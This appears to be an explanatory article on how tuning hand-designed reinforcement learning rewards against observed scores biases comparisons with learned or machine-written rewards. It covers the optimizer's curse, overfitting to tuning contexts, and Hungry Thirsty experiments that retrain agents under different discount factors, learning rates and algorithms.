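# Evaluation bias from tuning hand-designed reward functions against observed performance

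## Reward functions, task metrics and tuning by hand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A person often writes the reward function, the rule that assigns those rewards, and usually adjusts its numbers after watching what the trained program does. Researchers then compare the hand-tuned function with one that an algorithm inferred from data or found by search. The two have often been developed with different numbers of attempts and different knowledge of the test, so the comparison can be biased towards one of them for reasons that have little to do with which is better.

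### Agents, policies and training runs

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on (a simulated robot, a game board, a road) is its *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the *reward function* returns a number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of each available action in every state. Training changes the policy to maximize the total reward.

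The adding up usually involves a discount. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent maximises the expected value of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rule of thumb: the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. That makes roughly 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and two steps at γ = 0.5, so the discount factor can decide whether a reward at the end of a long walk is worth the walk.

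Q-learning, one of the simplest learning algorithms, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the discounted sum that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. After each step the algorithm moves the entry towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions b available there, and α is the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, because otherwise it might never find a better action. Settings that a person fixes before training starts, such as α, ε and, in practice, γ, are called *hyperparameters*.

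A training run turns an untrained agent into a finished policy, and its result depends partly on chance, through the agent's random actions, the starting values in the table and random events in the environment. The computer draws all of these from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*. Training with the same reward function and algorithm but a different seed gives a different agent, sometimes a much worse one. The score of a single run is therefore a noisy measurement of how good the reward function is.

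### The reward that trains and the metric that judges

A *task metric* measures what the designer wants from the agent, such as its success rate, the distance it covers or the number of collisions. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* why designers seldom use the task metric as the reward. Task metrics are often sparse, with 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so an agent that has not yet succeeded learns little from them. Designers therefore write a dense reward that also gives credit for partial progress, mostly by trial and error. In the paper's survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

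*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of methods that write and revise rewards in rounds, illustrates the gap between reward and task metric with a robot that has to lift a cube and hold it up for two seconds. The reward adds up terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The metric is the share of test episodes with a full two-second hold. A robot that reaches well but never lifts the cube can earn a fair amount of reward and still score zero on the metric.

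Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this separation into a formal problem. They took their vocabulary from evolution and called the judging measure *fitness*. Evolution gave animals pleasures and pains that steer behaviour from moment to moment, while reproductive success settles whether the steering was any good. In their definition an agent A learns in an environment E drawn from some distribution, under a reward function r, and produces a history h(A, E, r). A fitness function F assigns that history a number. The optimal reward function is

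r* = argmax over r of the expected value of F(h(A, E, r))

with the expectation taken over the environments. In plain terms: find the reward whose trained agent does best on the task metric, on average over the situations that matter.

Later authors call this the *reward design problem*. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) restate it in *Eureka*, adding that the designer can learn the fitness only by submitting a policy and reading off its score, so in practice someone has to train an agent to find out how good a reward function is. The restatement also refers to one world model, whereas Singh and colleagues used a distribution of environments, and a reward that is best in one environment may not be best across many. In both versions, r* may change when the agent changes, because the reward has to suit the learning algorithm.

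### Hungry Thirsty

Singh and colleagues tested their definition in a small grid world that Booth and colleagues later adapted. The grid has 6 × 6 squares (4 × 4 in some versions), and walls block some moves. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. The agent can move in the four compass directions, eat, or drink. It is hungry at every step unless it ate on the step before. Eating works only at the food, and only when the agent is not thirsty. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

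The task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. In the adapted version, an episode lasts 200 steps, so the metric is a whole number below 200. Drinking does not directly add to the count, but an agent that ignores water soon cannot eat.

The reward function sees only hunger and thirst, which leaves four reward constants to choose, written [a, b, c, d].

| Constant | Condition of the agent | Task metric used as reward | Best reward that Singh and colleagues found |
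|---|---|---|---|
| a | hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| b | hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| c | not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| d | neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column comes from an exhaustive search over 3,240 reward functions, in which each agent lived for 75,000 steps. A reward function that, like the metric, rewarded only not being hungry performed very poorly. The best one differs from it by making being hungry and thirsty slightly worse than being only hungry. The difference, b − a, is 0.04, and fitness fell quickly on either side of that value. Some reward functions that favoured drinking more strongly kept the agent's thirst quenched far more of the time, but it ate less.

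### One round of tuning

Hardly anyone searches 3,240 candidate reward functions by hand. Suppose a designer reasons that being both hungry and thirsty is the worst condition and being neither is the best, and that not being thirsty deserves some reward because the agent cannot eat while thirsty. She sets the rewards to [−1, 0.8, 0.5, 1] and trains an agent. The agent walks to the water and stays there, drinking.

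That is the correct solution to the problem she set, even though her task metric is close to zero. With its thirst quenched, the agent collects 0.8 on most steps. Going to the food earns it 1 a step, but only until thirst returns, on average about ten steps after the last drink. On the larger grid, the walk to the food takes at least five of those steps. The agent then loses 1 on every step it walks back thirsty.

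So she lowers b to −0.1, which makes staying at the water a small steady loss, and trains again. If the number of steps without hunger rises, she keeps the change and perhaps tries −0.05, or a bigger reward for eating. If it doesn't, she reverts the change or begins to suspect the learning rate. Real designers talk in much the same way. One participant in Booth and colleagues' user study said, "I realized I'm penalizing the H ∧ T state too much", meaning hungry and thirsty. Another, when setting one of the four constants, decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value".

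Her evidence is weaker than it looks. In that study, the food and water moved to new random corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, and on the larger grid the walk between them could take 5 or 16 steps. A better count after she changes a constant may come from the new constant, an easier layout, or lucky exploration early in the run.

How much the constants matter seems to vary a lot from task to task. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* found that performance peaked in a narrow range of values. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which used simulated human arms, reports a wider range that worked about equally well. Its rewards combine a distance term, an effort term and a bonus for completing the task. In a choice reaction task without the effort term, any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 produced 100% accuracy, although large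 weights slowed training. Too much weight on effort did make the agent fail. When accuracy varies this little across a range of weights, an extra week of tuning within that range improves final accuracy very little.

### What hand-tuned rewards compete with

Inverse reinforcement learning methods learn a reward function from recordings of an expert performing the task. The algorithm searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is at least as good as any alternative. In Hungry Thirsty, the recordings would show the expert going back and forth between water and food, and the algorithm would search for values of [a, b, c, d] that make this the best available plan. Many values fit, because doubling all four constants doesn't change which plan is best, and setting them all to zero makes every plan equally good. The method therefore needs another principle for choosing among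 them.

Giving preferences takes less effort, because the person only has to watch two clips of behaviour and say which is better. The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to fit a reward function to these answers. If a candidate reward function gives the two clips total rewards R₁ and R₂, the model sets the probability that the person prefers the first at e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). The algorithm then adjusts the reward function to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

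Inverse reward design, as Booth and colleagues describe it, treats the reward function a designer has written as an observation about the true goal and tries to infer the goal from it. Roy describes the familiar failure that motivates the method, in which a designer has certain scenarios in mind and the agent eventually reaches circumstances the designer did not foresee, where the same numbers can do harm. For example, constants chosen with food and water in neighbouring corners in mind are good evidence of the goal in that layout, but weaker evidence when the food and water are in opposite corners.

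Machine-written rewards are the newest alternative to hand-designed ones. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the environment's source code with the reward removed. The model wrote sixteen reward programs. The system trained an agent on each, scored the agents on the task metric, and returned the best program to the model with a summary of how its components had behaved during training. The model then wrote sixteen more, and the process ran for five rounds in all. Ma and colleagues compared the machine-written rewards with the *reference reward*, the hand-designed reward that ships with the benchmark environment. Among later systems, *RF-Agent* (2026) includes a prompt that directs the model to adjust the weights inside an existing reward based on its training results. *ROOT* (2026) trains, observes and refines until a budget runs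 out, then picks the agent whose recorded behaviour best matches the request.

These systems search for a reward function because they have no examples to fit one to. When there are recorded routes or stated preferences, an algorithm can adjust a candidate reward to reduce its disagreement with them, but a sentence describing a task offers no such examples. A reward program gets a score only after a full training run, and the score doesn't show which constant to change or in which direction. The systems therefore propose rewards, train with them and compare the results, as a human designer does, but on a larger scale. The resemblance goes further, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* observes that most machine-written rewards are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. The same study also describes a method that does involve fitting, called R*, in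 which critic programs written by a language model compare stretches of behaviour and the system refits the numbers in each reward to those preferences.

Suppose a designer's tuned constants yield 90 steps without hunger, while a reward fitted to demonstrations yields 75. The designer may have tried forty sets of constants while the algorithm made a single fit. She may also have tuned on the same layouts and seeds used for the final score. And she may have tuned against the metric itself, while the people who gave the demonstrations were also pursuing other goals, such as keeping the walking short. If eighty machine-written programs are compared with one reference reward that somebody finished years earlier, similar inequalities could put the reference reward at a disadvantage. In either case, the result may reflect differences in effort and access rather than in the quality of the reward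 functions.

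## Why the best of many tuned rewards looks better than it is

A designer might try forty sets of reward constants and report the best score. Each score depends partly on luck, and the highest one probably benefited from more luck than most. If she trains new agents with the winning constants, she should expect a lower score, even though she measured every set honestly.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, writing for decision analysts, who choose the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, traces the term to them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the effect maximization bias and notes that it also occurs in Q-learning, because the update takes the maximum over several noisy table entries. The general term is *selection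 bias*, the expected amount by which the top score in a noisy comparison exceeds the winner's true value.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that assumes only that each score is right on average. Let W be the reward with the highest score and B the reward with the highest true value. W's score is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so score minus true value is at least as large for W as for B. This difference averages zero for B, which was not chosen for its score, so it averages zero or more for W.

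### The parts of a score

The proof gives the direction of the bias, but its size depends on how much the candidates vary and why. Suppose the task metric is a success rate and the designer tries K reward functions, training n agents on each with different seeds. Candidate k then gets the average score

score_k = m + g_k + e_k + noise_k

Here m is the average quality of the rewards this designer writes, and g_k is how far candidate k is above or below that average across the environments she has in mind. e_k is how well the candidate happens to suit the one environment she tunes in. For example, its constants may work because food and water are close together there. The last term is noise from the random seeds. If single runs have standard deviation σ, averaging over n seeds leaves noise with variance s² = σ²/n.

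Assume that g, e and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, and add their variances to get v. Each score is then m plus a normal variable with standard deviation √v, and the best of K such scores is on average

m + c_K √v

where c_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. Smith and Winkler's table, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula (0.2069 ln ln K + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 1.87 at K = 20 and 2.42 at K = 80. The curve flattens quickly.

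The designer sees only the total, so she can't tell how much of the winner's excess came from each term. On average, though, there is a simple answer. If independent normal terms add up to a total t, the expected value of each one is t times its share of the variance:

expected g, given total t = (variance of g / v) × t

A term that varies a lot can easily produce a high total, so it usually accounts for more of one. This rule also holds for the winner, because the designer picked it on its total alone. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same rule to language models that rewrite their own instructions. The paper notes that the rule was used earlier as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

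### Twenty attempts at one task

The following numbers are invented but not extreme. The average reward function gives a success rate of m = 0.60. Single runs have standard deviation σ = 0.20, and the designer trains five agents per candidate, so the noise has variance 0.04/5 = 0.008. The variances of g and e are 0.004 and 0.006, so the total variance v is 0.018, and its square root is 0.134.

With twenty candidates, the best score exceeds m by 1.87 × 0.134 = 0.25 on average, so she reports about 0.85. Of that excess, the noise accounts for 8/18 (0.11), fit to the tuning environment for 6/18 (0.08), and quality that carries over to new environments for 4/18 (0.06). If she retrains with the same constants on fresh seeds, the expected score falls to 0.74. In new environments from the intended range, it falls to 0.66.

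| Candidates tried | Reported score of the best | Same reward, fresh seeds | Same reward, new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.756 | 0.687 | 0.635 |
| 20 | 0.850 | 0.739 | 0.656 |
| 80 | 0.925 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

This reward has a reported lead of 0.25 over a learned reward that was fitted and tested once, from a method whose average quality is also 0.60. In new environments, 0.19 of that lead disappears. The other 0.06 is real, because the designer has found a better reward than she usually writes. But she needed twenty attempts to find it, and the learned method would have gained the same 0.06 from twenty attempts if it varies as much between attempts. A fully held-out test would still put the hand-designed reward ahead, even though the two methods in this example are equally good by construction.

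In principle, she could correct the 0.85 by calculation instead of retraining. Smith and Winkler propose mixing each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high scores down. Ben-Haim questions where the necessary probability distributions would come from. The designer faces this problem if she has trained in only one environment. She can estimate the noise variance from the spread between seeds, and the variance of g and e together from the remaining spread between candidates, but she can't separate g from e.

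### What more seeds can fix

Extra seeds reduce only the noise. With fifty seeds per candidate instead of five, the noise variance falls to 0.0008. The best of twenty candidates then has a reported score of about 0.79, and it scores 0.78 on fresh seeds and 0.67 in new environments. The drop between fresh seeds and new environments grows from 0.08 to 0.11 because, with less noise, the designer gets better at picking rewards that suit her tuning environment.

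de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, work out the noise part exactly for candidates that are equally good. With normal noise, the winner's excess in average score falls with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many seeds halve it. They also prove that real differences between candidates can only reduce this kind of bias, because a clearly better candidate tends to win whatever the luck. In the worked example, noise would add 0.17 to the winner's score if all twenty rewards were equally good, against 0.11 as things stand. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, had to replace their simulated figures for candidates of unequal value, but the same pattern held in the corrected ones.

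Measurements from reinforcement learning are consistent with this, though they concern hyperparameters, not reward constants. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 250 runs of every setting in every environment of a small suite of control tasks to estimate the true best settings of DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. It then checked how much selecting settings from fewer runs overstated performance. The bias approached zero as the number of seeds grew. With ten or fewer seeds, which the paper describes as common in the literature, tuning separately for each environment produced a bias several times larger than choosing one setting for all environments. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the settings that look good can depend strongly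 on the tuning seed.

*An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (2021) provides a counter-example. The study ran every parameter setting fifty times, picked the setting with the lowest error and ran it fifty more times. For the algorithm whose curves are shown, the new runs did not differ significantly from the old, which is about what the model predicts for fifty seeds. The check does not measure e, because the new runs used the same task.

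An inflated score is also a different problem from a bad choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the two for supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. They call the gap between the winner's validation score and its true performance *meta-overfitting*. *Overtuning* occurs when the search drops a setting it has already found for one that scores higher but is actually worse. Overtuning requires such a gap, but a gap doesn't always lead to overtuning, because an overstatement that affects all candidates equally doesn't change their ranking.

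They reanalysed tuning records from seven large studies, leaving out runs in which tuning had barely improved on the starting point. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the search ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. Tuning by validation score therefore seems worth doing, though it occasionally gives a worse result. The last column of the table above supports this, since its values rise with every row, though slowly.

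### Fitting a range and overfitting a test

Whether the 0.08 from environment fit is a fault depends on where the agent will work. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish *fitting* from *overfitting* using a target distribution, the range of environments the method is intended for. A method is fitted if it is customized to that range and does worse outside it, and overfitted if it is customized to the test and does worse across the range. On these definitions fitting is always good and overfitting is always bad, so anyone defending a specialised method should declare a narrower target.

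If a robot will only work in the one warehouse where its designer tuned the reward, the e term belongs in the score, and 0.74 is the right number to report. If the designer means the reward for warehouses in general, the right number is 0.66. The 0.11 that came from lucky seeds doesn't belong in either number. If a comparison doesn't state its target range, readers can't tell whether a reward tuned hard to one benchmark is a success or a failure.

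Whiteson and colleagues wrote about learning algorithms, but their explanation of why reinforcement learning is especially prone to this bias also applies to reward constants. In supervised learning, data are usually scarce, so the designer remains unsure what the test will look like and has to build something robust. In reinforcement learning, she usually has the simulator. She can generate as much data as she likes and try many variations, so by the time of the test she may have almost no uncertainty left about the environment. In their extreme case, a program that simply contains the best policy for a well-known benchmark would beat every competitor that has to learn. They propose testing on environments sampled from the target range, which is one of the held-out methods for reinforcement learning.

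Booth and colleagues wrote a definition for rewards specifically. They define a *learning context* as the combination of a learning algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment. Let D be the range of contexts for which someone intends the reward, and let D₁ be the one or more contexts used for tuning. Write M(r, D) for the expected task metric of agents trained with reward r in contexts from D. A reward r₁ is *overfit* to D₁ if there is some other reward r₂ such that

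M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

A reward r₁ is overfit if another reward r₂ does worse than r₁ where the designer tuned but better over the range she cares about. Suppose r₁ gives a success rate of 0.74 in the tuning context and 0.66 over the range. If r₂ gives 0.70 and 0.68, then r₁ is overfit. If the only alternative gives 0.70 and 0.64, r₁'s score still drops by 0.08, but r₁ is not overfit by comparison because it remains the better reward over the range.

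Both lines of the definition use expected values, so a reward that wins only because of lucky seeds has an inflated score but isn't overfit in this sense. The definition covers fit to a particular discount factor or learning rate as well as to an environment, so e in the worked example should include any such fit. Because r₂ can be any reward, including one that nobody has tried, no finite set of experiments can quite rule out overfitting, though a single counter-example is enough to establish it.

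Under the worked example's assumptions, in about 28% of randomly chosen pairs of the designer's candidates, the one that is truly better in the tuning environment is worse over the range. If she judges by five-seed scores instead of true values, she puts about 34% of pairs in the wrong order.

### When the learned side has had more attempts

So far the hand-designed reward has had the advantage, but the same algebra applies to learned rewards. The excess depends on the number of candidates and on how much they vary. Suppose the designer tried five sets of constants and the developers of a learned reward tried twenty versions, with the same average quality and the same variances. Then c is 1.16 for the hand-designed reward and 1.87 for the learned one. The reported scores are 0.76 and 0.85, so the learned reward leads by 0.09. In new environments the lead shrinks to 0.02. The other 0.07 or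 so comes from noise and environment fit, and in a published table it could easily pass for a modest improvement.

For machine-written rewards, the number of attempts is often known. *Eureka* tries eighty programs, and the last row of the table shows how much choosing the best of eighty independent candidates would inflate a reported score. The reference reward it is compared with is finished code that had an unknown amount of tuning, which may have been done for a different learning algorithm.

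Attempts are much easier to overlook when the reward is fitted to demonstrations or preferences, because the paper describes one fit. The reward learner has its own hyperparameters, such as network size, learning rate and stopping time, and the agent trained on the learned reward has more. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent reinforcement learning algorithms have dozens of hyperparameters, not counting those of the neural network. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* attributes highly optimistic published results to selection bias, especially for algorithms with more hyperparameters. If researchers keep the settings that produce the best task metric, every setting they tried counts as an attempt.

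Attempts to improve the prompt also go uncounted. Whoever wrote the instructions that tell a language model how to write a reward probably saw poor results and changed the wording. Each change is a choice made after seeing scores, though it isn't equivalent to one more candidate, because it affects every program the model writes afterwards.

Hu and Tang measured how misleading such choices can be when a program makes them. In each round, a language model received its current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final score on it exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

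Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. With 16 validation questions from a set of banking enquiries, GEPA's own scores showed an improvement of 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2 points. These were text tasks, and none of the systems wrote rewards, but reward tuning follows the same cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. Hu and Tang expect tasks with random outcomes to add noise and make the overstatement larger.

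Attempts can also go unreported when a reward is learned from preference data. Suppose a team collects two hundred comparisons, watches the agent fail, and then collects three hundred more on clips that resemble the failure. The paper may report a reward learned from five hundred comparisons without mentioning the first attempt. The team used the task metric, or at least its own impression of the agent, to choose the additional comparisons, much as a designer uses it to decide which constant to change.

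### Where the model fails

The model treats the candidates as independent draws, but in real tuning they are related. A designer who raises b from −0.1 to −0.05 gets nearly the same reward, with g and e close to their old values, so forty small adjustments may amount to only a handful of independent attempts. Booth and colleagues concede that their definition of overfitting has a similar limitation. They suspect that someone who has tested a reward with one algorithm is more likely to test it next with new hyperparameters for that algorithm than with a different algorithm, so the contexts are not independent samples either.

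Dependence can also increase the bias. A designer who learns from each result may fit her reward to the peculiarities of her environment faster than if she drew rewards at random. Schneider and colleagues describe an experiment by Schröder and others on 64 datasets that compared random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose the next setting. Bayesian optimization produced more inflated scores, though it also did slightly better on separate test data. Larger validation sets reduced the bias from picking the final winner, but the bias from adapting to the scores could persist.

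Reusing the same test complicates this further. Hu and Tang compared their loops with a model in which every decision uses new questions. With 16 questions, the average overstatement for changes accepted in the first round was 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. For changes accepted later, against an instruction that had itself won an earlier round, it was 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7. One possible reason is that an instruction that won partly by luck has an inflated score, which later changes then have to beat. A designer who keeps comparing new constants with one remarkably good old run may reject real improvements for the same reason. Statistics has general theorems about repeated use of test data that don't need this model's assumptions.

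The noise may not be independent between candidates either. If the designer trains all twenty rewards on the same seeds and layouts, an easy layout helps all of them. Ben-Haim's notes include Smith and Winkler's argument that such positive correlation reduces the bias. If half of the noise variance in the worked example were common to all candidates, noise would add 0.06 to the winner's score instead of 0.11. The common half doesn't affect which candidate she chooses, but it does affect the comparison with the learned reward if that reward ran on different layouts, because one side may have had the easier test.

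The normal distribution also allows success rates above 1, which are impossible. In the model, the winner scores above 1 about 3% of the time with twenty candidates and about 11% with eighty. Real noise shrinks as scores approach the limit. In the simulated-arm task where a wide range of bonus weights all gave perfect accuracy, picking the best weight by accuracy can't have inflated the result. In the middle of the scale, training runs sometimes fail outright, and the resulting scores don't look normally distributed. Hu and Tang found a similar pattern, with occasional disastrous rewrites among many ordinary ones. When they predicted what fraction of a winner's measured lead would hold up on other questions, the normal model was off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.034 for the actual distribution of effects.

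In practice the biggest obstacle may be finding out K, the number of reward functions tried. Participants in Booth and colleagues' user study tried 4.1 reward functions on average in a one-hour session, and we know this only because the researchers kept a log. Designers rarely record how many versions they tried, and constants borrowed from an earlier project also reflect the tuning done there.

A rough guess at the number of candidates is often good enough. In the worked example, going from one candidate to five adds 0.16 to the expected score, while going from 20 to 40 adds only about 0.04. Knowing whether a side tuned at all therefore matters far more than knowing whether it tuned for a week or a month.

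### Tuning as part of the method

Someone who designs rewards by hand could reply that tuning is part of hand design. Nobody claims to get the constants right on the first attempt, and judging the method by its first draft would be like judging a learning algorithm before it has seen its data. On this view, it is unfair to discount the final result because it took twenty attempts.

Much of this is right. In the worked example, the tuned reward is better than the designer's average by 0.06 in new environments, so someone who needs a reward tomorrow should use it. If the designer will always be able to see the success rate when she does this kind of work, hiding it from her during the comparison would be artificial. Whiteson and colleagues analyse a designer who cares only about her score, because they want tests that even such a person can't exploit, but they add that real bias is "typically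 implicit and unintentional".

The objection doesn't make the 0.85 reliable, however. Tuning is a legitimate way to choose a reward, but the scores that guided the choice can't also be an unbiased measure of the result. Retraining with fresh seeds removes only the part of the score that would have disappeared anyway the next time somebody trained an agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a common two-stage procedure of this kind for hyperparameters, and warns that ten runs per setting in the selection stage may still pick the wrong one.

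How to treat the remaining 0.06 depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing between two finished rewards should count it in full, however many attempts each reward took. A researcher who claims that people write better rewards than an algorithm can infer is comparing two *design procedures*, and a procedure includes its number of attempts. Comparing twenty attempts with one therefore tests the number of attempts as much as the methods. The researcher can give both sides equal resources, which requires deciding how to weigh a person's hours against a computer's, or can report how each side improves with more attempts. For a team that can do only one training run on a real robot, the first row of the table is the relevant one, and it shows the two methods performing equally well.

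Booth and colleagues suggest keeping the two roles apart by defining the reward twice. The first version states the problem and stays fixed. The second is a kind of hyperparameter, meant to help a particular algorithm learn. The designer can tune the second version as much as she likes because it isn't used to judge the agent. As with any other hyperparameter, a setting chosen for its score needs a new test before anyone reports that score.

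## Experiments that retrain agents under the same reward in new conditions

A researcher can retest a finished reward function by using it unchanged to train new agents in a different learning context. Booth and colleagues did this in Hungry Thirsty. They let each of the reward function's four constants take nine values (0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1), dropped rewards that obviously make endless drinking the best plan, and kept 5,196 reward functions. They then trained Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes, with ten runs per setting. The standard setting had a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05. Other settings lowered the discount factor to 0.8 or 0.5, or raised the learning rate to 0.25. The experiment took about 208,000 training runs in total, far more than ordinary tuning involves.

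Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN is a refinement of DQN, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly. Each run with a neural network took between 3 and 11 minutes, which made the full grid impractical, so they instead tested 107 reward functions that practitioners had written in the paper's user study. Under all of these functions, the best plan is the right one when food and water are in neighbouring corners. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, again with ten runs per reward.

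The score is the total number of steps without hunger during training, so it depends on both how fast an agent learns and how well it eventually performs. A designer who cares only about final performance might rank the same rewards differently.

### Rewards that work in one context and fail in another

Booth and colleagues selected the rewards whose scores differed most between two contexts and trained new agents on them, 1,000 per context for Q-learning and 30 for the neural networks. The table shows four of these cases. The numbers are average steps without hunger per 200-step episode, calculated from the midpoints of the published intervals.

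| Reward [a, b, c, d] | Works with | Fails with |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | γ = 0.8: 47 | γ = 0.99: 6 |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | γ = 0.99: 50 | γ = 0.5: 5 |
| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | α = 0.05: 39 | α = 0.25: 14 |
| [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] | DDQN: 28 | A2C: 3 |

The discount factor probably matters so much because it determines how much a distant meal is worth. Under [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], a hungry agent loses 0.1 a step if it has drunk and only 0.05 if it is thirsty. An agent that drinks therefore loses an extra 0.05 a step until it reaches the food, which is at least five steps away on the larger grid. At γ = 0.99 that loss is trivial, because a meal five steps away keeps 95% of its value. At γ = 0.5 the meal keeps 3%, and under the same reward constants the best plan is to stay thirsty and never eat.

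The reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] probably fails for another reason, slow learning. A hungry agent loses 1 on every step, so the entries in its table have to fall towards −100 at γ = 0.99, but only towards −5 at γ = 0.8. If the table starts near zero, that takes very roughly 2,000 updates per entry at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.8. The 2,000 episodes provide about 460 updates per entry.

The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] also illustrates selection bias. In the original ten runs, it averaged a total of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In the 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The failure under A2C is real, but the gap shrank by almost half, as expected when a case is picked for its large gap. The published intervals for the new averages are probably too narrow, since their width implies that single scores span at most 225,000, which is less than the original DDQN average.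 A rank test that doesn't assume this limit still gives p < 0.01.

### The best reward in each context

Each of the four Q-learning settings had a different best reward. To check that this wasn't luck, Booth and colleagues compared the best reward from one setting with the top three from another, using 1,000 new runs in the first setting. The first setting's own best reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

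The two exceptions both involve the winner at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. At γ = 0.8 it averaged 54 steps without hunger per episode, while the reward chosen as best for that setting averaged 44. At γ = 0.5 it was also slightly ahead of the local winner. It therefore did well at all three discount factors, although ten runs had not placed it in the top three at γ = 0.8. It was less robust to the learning rate, falling to 27 at α = 0.25, against 38 for the best reward there.

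The best reward differed between algorithms in five of the six pairs. PPO and A2C both did best with [0, 0, 1, 1], which is the task metric. Singh and colleagues had found that a reward of this kind performed very poorly with their agent, so whether a denser reward is better than the task metric may also depend on the algorithm.

### Do the rankings agree?

Because a few dramatic reversals among thousands of rewards might not matter much to a designer, Booth and colleagues also compared whole rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation τ is the number of pairs of reward functions that the two contexts put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The paper uses τ_b, which corrects for ties. Without ties, the share of pairs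 in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which the last column shows.

| Contexts compared | Rewards | τ_b | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 56.5% |
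| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

Taken at face value, these numbers mean that someone who knows which of two rewards is better at γ = 0.99 could predict which is better at γ = 0.5 barely more often than by chance.

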